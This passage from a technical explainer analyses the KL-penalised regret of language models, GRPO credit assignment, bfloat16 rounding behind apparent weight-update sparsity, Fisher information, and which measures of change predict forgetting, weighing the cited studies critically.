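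A falling LLC is therefore harder to interpret, because flat directions lower the LLC whether they come from a simpler solution or from units that have stopped working. Elliott and colleagues attribute the late fall in the cheese grid to simplification. One way to test this would be to train copies of an early and a late checkpoint on the same new task. If the late copy learns much more slowly, damage becomes a serious alternative explanation.

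### The regret of a language model with a KL penalty

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to extend the text. The reward usually arrives when the response is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one. Because the reward depends only on the complete response, one can treat the whole response y to a prompt x as a single action, and the task as a bandit with an enormous number of arms.

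Developers often penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π′(y) ),

which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, give the common form of the objective:

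J(w) = E[ r(x, y) − κ KL( π_w(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ].

Here κ is the weight of the penalty. (Papers usually write it as β, the letter used above for the inverse temperature.)

For a single prompt, and for policies that can be any distribution over responses, the regret has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/κ ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

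r(y) = κ log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + κ log Z.

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − κ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] = κ log Z − κ KL(π ‖ π*).

The term κ log Z is the same for every policy, and the divergence is never negative. So π* is the best policy, κ log Z is the best attainable value, and the regret is

G(π) = κ KL(π ‖ π*).

With many prompts, it is the average of this quantity over prompts.

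### What the penalty repairs

The two-armed bandit had no minimum, because regret kept falling as θ went to infinity. Adding a penalty with weight 0.5 for departing from a reference policy that picks each arm half the time creates a minimum at θ = 2, so the geometric tools can be applied there. At that minimum, the policy picks the paying arm with probability 0.88, and the regret has a positive curvature of about 0.052.

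The best policy is random, but its penalised return is κ log Z for every response. Elliott and colleagues' proof for regret does not apply directly because it requires every episode's regret to be non-negative. Under other policies, a single response can have a penalised return above κ log Z, which makes its regret negative.

There is also a link to supervised learning. A model trained on samples from π* would minimise KL(π* ‖ π_w), the same divergence with its arguments swapped. When the two distributions are close, both versions are approximately

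½ Σ (π_w(y) − π*(y))² / π*(y).

If the network can match π* exactly, the regret and the supervised loss have the same flat directions and the same LLC at that point.

With rewards of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, this suggests a way to estimate the LLC with less compute. One can draw responses from the reference model, keep every correct one, and keep each wrong one with probability e^(−1/κ), which is about 1 in 22,000 for κ = 0.1. The kept responses are exact samples from π*. They form a fixed dataset for the ordinary supervised estimator, so the sampler never has to generate text. This method works only for prompts that the reference model sometimes answers correctly and for checkpoints close to π*.

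### What the penalty leaves unsolved

Bad policies still lie on a nearly flat surface. In the bandit with the penalty, the slope at θ = −10 has a magnitude of about 0.00027, six times what it is without the penalty.

The optimum is also unknown in practice, because calculating Z exactly requires summing over every possible response. A real network may be unable to represent π*, in which case the divergence never reaches zero.

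Errors in the reward model change the optimal policy π*. If the reward model scores a response too highly by δ, the odds of that response under π* grow by a factor of e^(δ/κ). With κ = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. A policy can therefore have zero regret under the reward model and still give answers that people dislike.

Many training runs use no KL penalty, so the identity no longer applies, but the reference may still matter. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, for pass-or-fail rewards and a convex family of policies, policy gradient converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the family contains every distribution, this policy is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, which is also the limit of π* as κ goes to zero. Neural networks do not in general give a convex family,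 so the theorem can guide expectations about language models but does not guarantee the same result for them.

### Credit without a critic

GRPO trains language models without a critic. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It applies the result equally to every token in the response, even in a long proof with one decisive step. GRPO therefore has no critic surface to study, but its uniform weighting raises the question of how training distinguishes the tokens that mattered.

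Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that the backward pass already carries information about value. Their idealised model assumes that every step of generation is differentiable and that all randomness comes from outside noise. Differentiating the return backwards through this model gives a vector at each step called a *costate*, which is the derivative of future return with respect to the current state. The average of the costate over future noise equals the gradient of the value function.

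Real models choose discrete tokens, and derivatives cannot pass through that choice. They can still pass through attention, which connects each position to the earlier ones. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the error from the missing path at each token by

C √( H / log |V| ),

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and C is a constant. When the model is almost certain of its next token, the bound is small.

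The bound can become very loose over a long response. With an entropy of 0.3 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it is 0.16C per token. Even if the errors neither grow nor shrink as they pass backwards, the bounds add up to about 160C over 1,000 tokens. The analogy with the costate is also incomplete, because the vector that GRPO computes is not necessarily the derivative of the reward. It obeys the same kind of recursion as the costate, but it measures how a hidden state affects the log-probabilities of the tokens that followed, weighted by the response's score. Asadulaev and colleagues predict which pretraining checkpoints will gain most from reinforcement learning, and report that their theory helps to select checkpoints. A successful prediction would support the formula, though other theories might predict the same pattern.

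### Sparse updates or rounding?

The most discussed finding about the parameters of these models is that reinforcement learning seems to change few of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers. The matrices of changes had more than 99 per cent of their maximum rank, so the sparse updates were not confined to a few directions.

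They then retrained two models from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Average test scores were 1.6 and 2.4 points higher than with full training, and 94.0 and 90.5 per cent of the final weights matched those of the fully trained models. All the weights matched at a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the untrained model's weights would also match at that tolerance.

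Much of the apparent sparsity comes from number formats. Most of these models store or use their weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical update moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 26 updates in the same direction to change the weight's bfloat16 value.

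They measured this in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but about 99 per cent kept the same bfloat16 value. The training program also kept a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which the small changes accumulated. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model with 30 billion parameters and also attributes the sparsity to the conversion to bfloat16 rather than to the underlying update.

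| | What they compared | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Models before and after training, ignoring changes up to 10⁻⁵ | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Models before and after training, with a tolerance scaled to each weight | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | One update and the next | About 99% | Not compared |
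| *SparseRL-Sync* | One transfer of weights and the next | 99.3–99.4% | Not compared |

In the clearest test, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the sparsity vanished. Zhu and colleagues removed most of it by raising the learning rate. So the sparsity figures do not show that most weights are irrelevant or have zero gradients.

Rounding can also distort a landscape plot. In a model with a billion parameters, a step of length 1 in a random direction changes each weight by about 0.00003. In bfloat16, a weight of 0.02 rounds back to its original value after a change that small. A researcher who takes such a step in bfloat16 will leave many of the weights unchanged, and the plot may look flat where the true surface is not.

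### Where the updates go

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding hides small updates but argue that, beneath this effect, reinforcement learning keeps each step close to the current policy, and the structure of the pretrained model steers the step into directions of low curvature. They compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, against 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. The changes tended to avoid "principal" weights, those with the largest values in a low-rank approximation of each matrix.

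Weight size could explain part of this. Small updates visibly change small weights in every run, which would make the runs overlap more than expected by chance. Principal weights are often large, so bfloat16 rounding hides more of their changes. Zhu and colleagues found even less overlap with principal weights after excluding the small ones, but rounding would also produce that result. A baseline that matched weights by size would help separate the explanations.

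Their intervention has a similar weakness. They rotated or rearranged parts of two layers without changing what the network computes, and the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers. They call this strong causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates. But a rotation also moves the same functional change to different entries of the matrix, so the overlap should fall this way under almost any theory.

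Other evidence depends less on individual entries of the weight matrices. The matrices' main singular directions, which account for most of their effect, rotated much less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, even for two models matched on mathematics performance. Smaller updates rotate these directions less regardless of the training method, so a comparison at equal update size would be more informative. Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature because they thought measuring it would take too much computation for models that write long responses.

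*Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning are almost orthogonal in every layer. Updates can be almost orthogonal even if they change many of the same weights, because the sizes and directions of those changes may be unrelated.

### Fisher information as a guide to learning

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, take a different approach. For each weight they calculate the diagonal Fisher information F_i, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's own responses. They prove that the expected gradient for that weight satisfies

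|g_i| ≤ A √F_i,

where, in reinforcement learning, A is the typical spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. A weight that barely affects the model's responses therefore cannot have a large expected gradient, whatever the reward.

They tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. Before training, the 1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4 per cent of the 1 per cent with the largest gradients. They then trained only weights chosen by their initial Fisher information. Training 0.1 per cent of the weights achieved 85 per cent of the improvement from full training, and training 5 per cent achieved 99 per cent. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse.

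The Fisher information is low for many weights because they change the scores of likely next tokens by similar amounts. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally hardly changes the probabilities. At a single position, F_i is the variance of the weight's effects on the token scores, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. If the two drinks are equally likely, effects of 3 and 3 give a variance of 0, while effects of 3 and 1 give a variance of 1.

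This result seems to conflict with the claim that reinforcement learning avoids high curvature. The Hessian of the KL penalty at the reference model is κ times the Fisher matrix, so the weights that supported learning were those along which the penalty curves most sharply. However, the two studies address different questions. The Adam optimiser moves most weights by about the learning rate regardless of gradient size, so the map of visible changes may be a poor guide to which weights improve the model. Zhang and colleagues also measure each weight separately. In the earlier example where only the product xy matters, both weights have positive Fisher information, but the loss is flat when x grows as y shrinks. The LLC can detect this flat direction, which their diagonal measure misses.

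### Distance in behaviour predicts forgetting better

Shenfeld and colleagues asked which kind of change predicts how much a model forgets. In a small test case, they had a network say whether handwritten digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many policies could get a perfect score. They had also trained the network to recognise clothing, which let them measure what it forgot.

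On the digit task, the KL divergence from the original model to the new one accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. With language models, the KL divergence was still a strong predictor but accounted for less of the variance, at 71 per cent. A supervised model trained on the correct labelling closest to the original policy forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore leads to less forgetting because of the policy it reaches, not because of the training method itself.

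Weight change weighted by Fisher information was one of the weaker predictors, at 58 per cent, and this local measure at the starting model was a poor substitute for comparing the two policies directly. For small updates, half the squared Fisher-weighted distance approximates the KL divergence. The gap may have arisen because the updates were too large for that approximation, or because the researchers calculated the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task.

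### Susceptibilities for language models, and what they would cost

Elliott and colleagues propose extending susceptibilities to RLHF. Researchers would change how often a prompt appears or how much reward its responses receive, instead of how often the mouse starts in a given cell. They also suggest studying the reward model. Preference datasets are small compared with pretraining data. With less data, the posterior penalises errors less, so their theory predicts a bias towards simple but inaccurate solutions, such as rewarding long responses or lists. They report no RLHF experiment.

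Timaeus, the non-profit research group behind the proposal, may have begun groundwork for it. In July 2026 its public model page listed a one-billion-parameter language model whose file name mentions GRPO and negative sentiment, along with two other recent entries whose names begin with "rl-lm". The page contains no findings, so it is not evidence that the method works on these models.

The main obstacle for language models is the amount of text they would have to generate. In the cheese grid, one LLC estimate took up to 144 million episodes. The same number of 1,000-token responses would be 144 billion tokens for a single checkpoint. Supervised susceptibilities don't need new text, and Elliott and colleagues report that such work has been applied to models with more than a billion parameters. For policies, they suggest replacing regret with a learned value function or with something closer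 to a loss per token.

Only some of those 144 billion tokens would go towards measuring regret. If half the responses to a set of prompts are correct, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and estimating its average with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 independent responses, or 250 million tokens. The large batches in the cheese grid mainly kept the sampler's gradients accurate. A sampler that worked with noisier gradients could therefore save far more computation than a faster way of scoring responses, as long as it still explored the right region.
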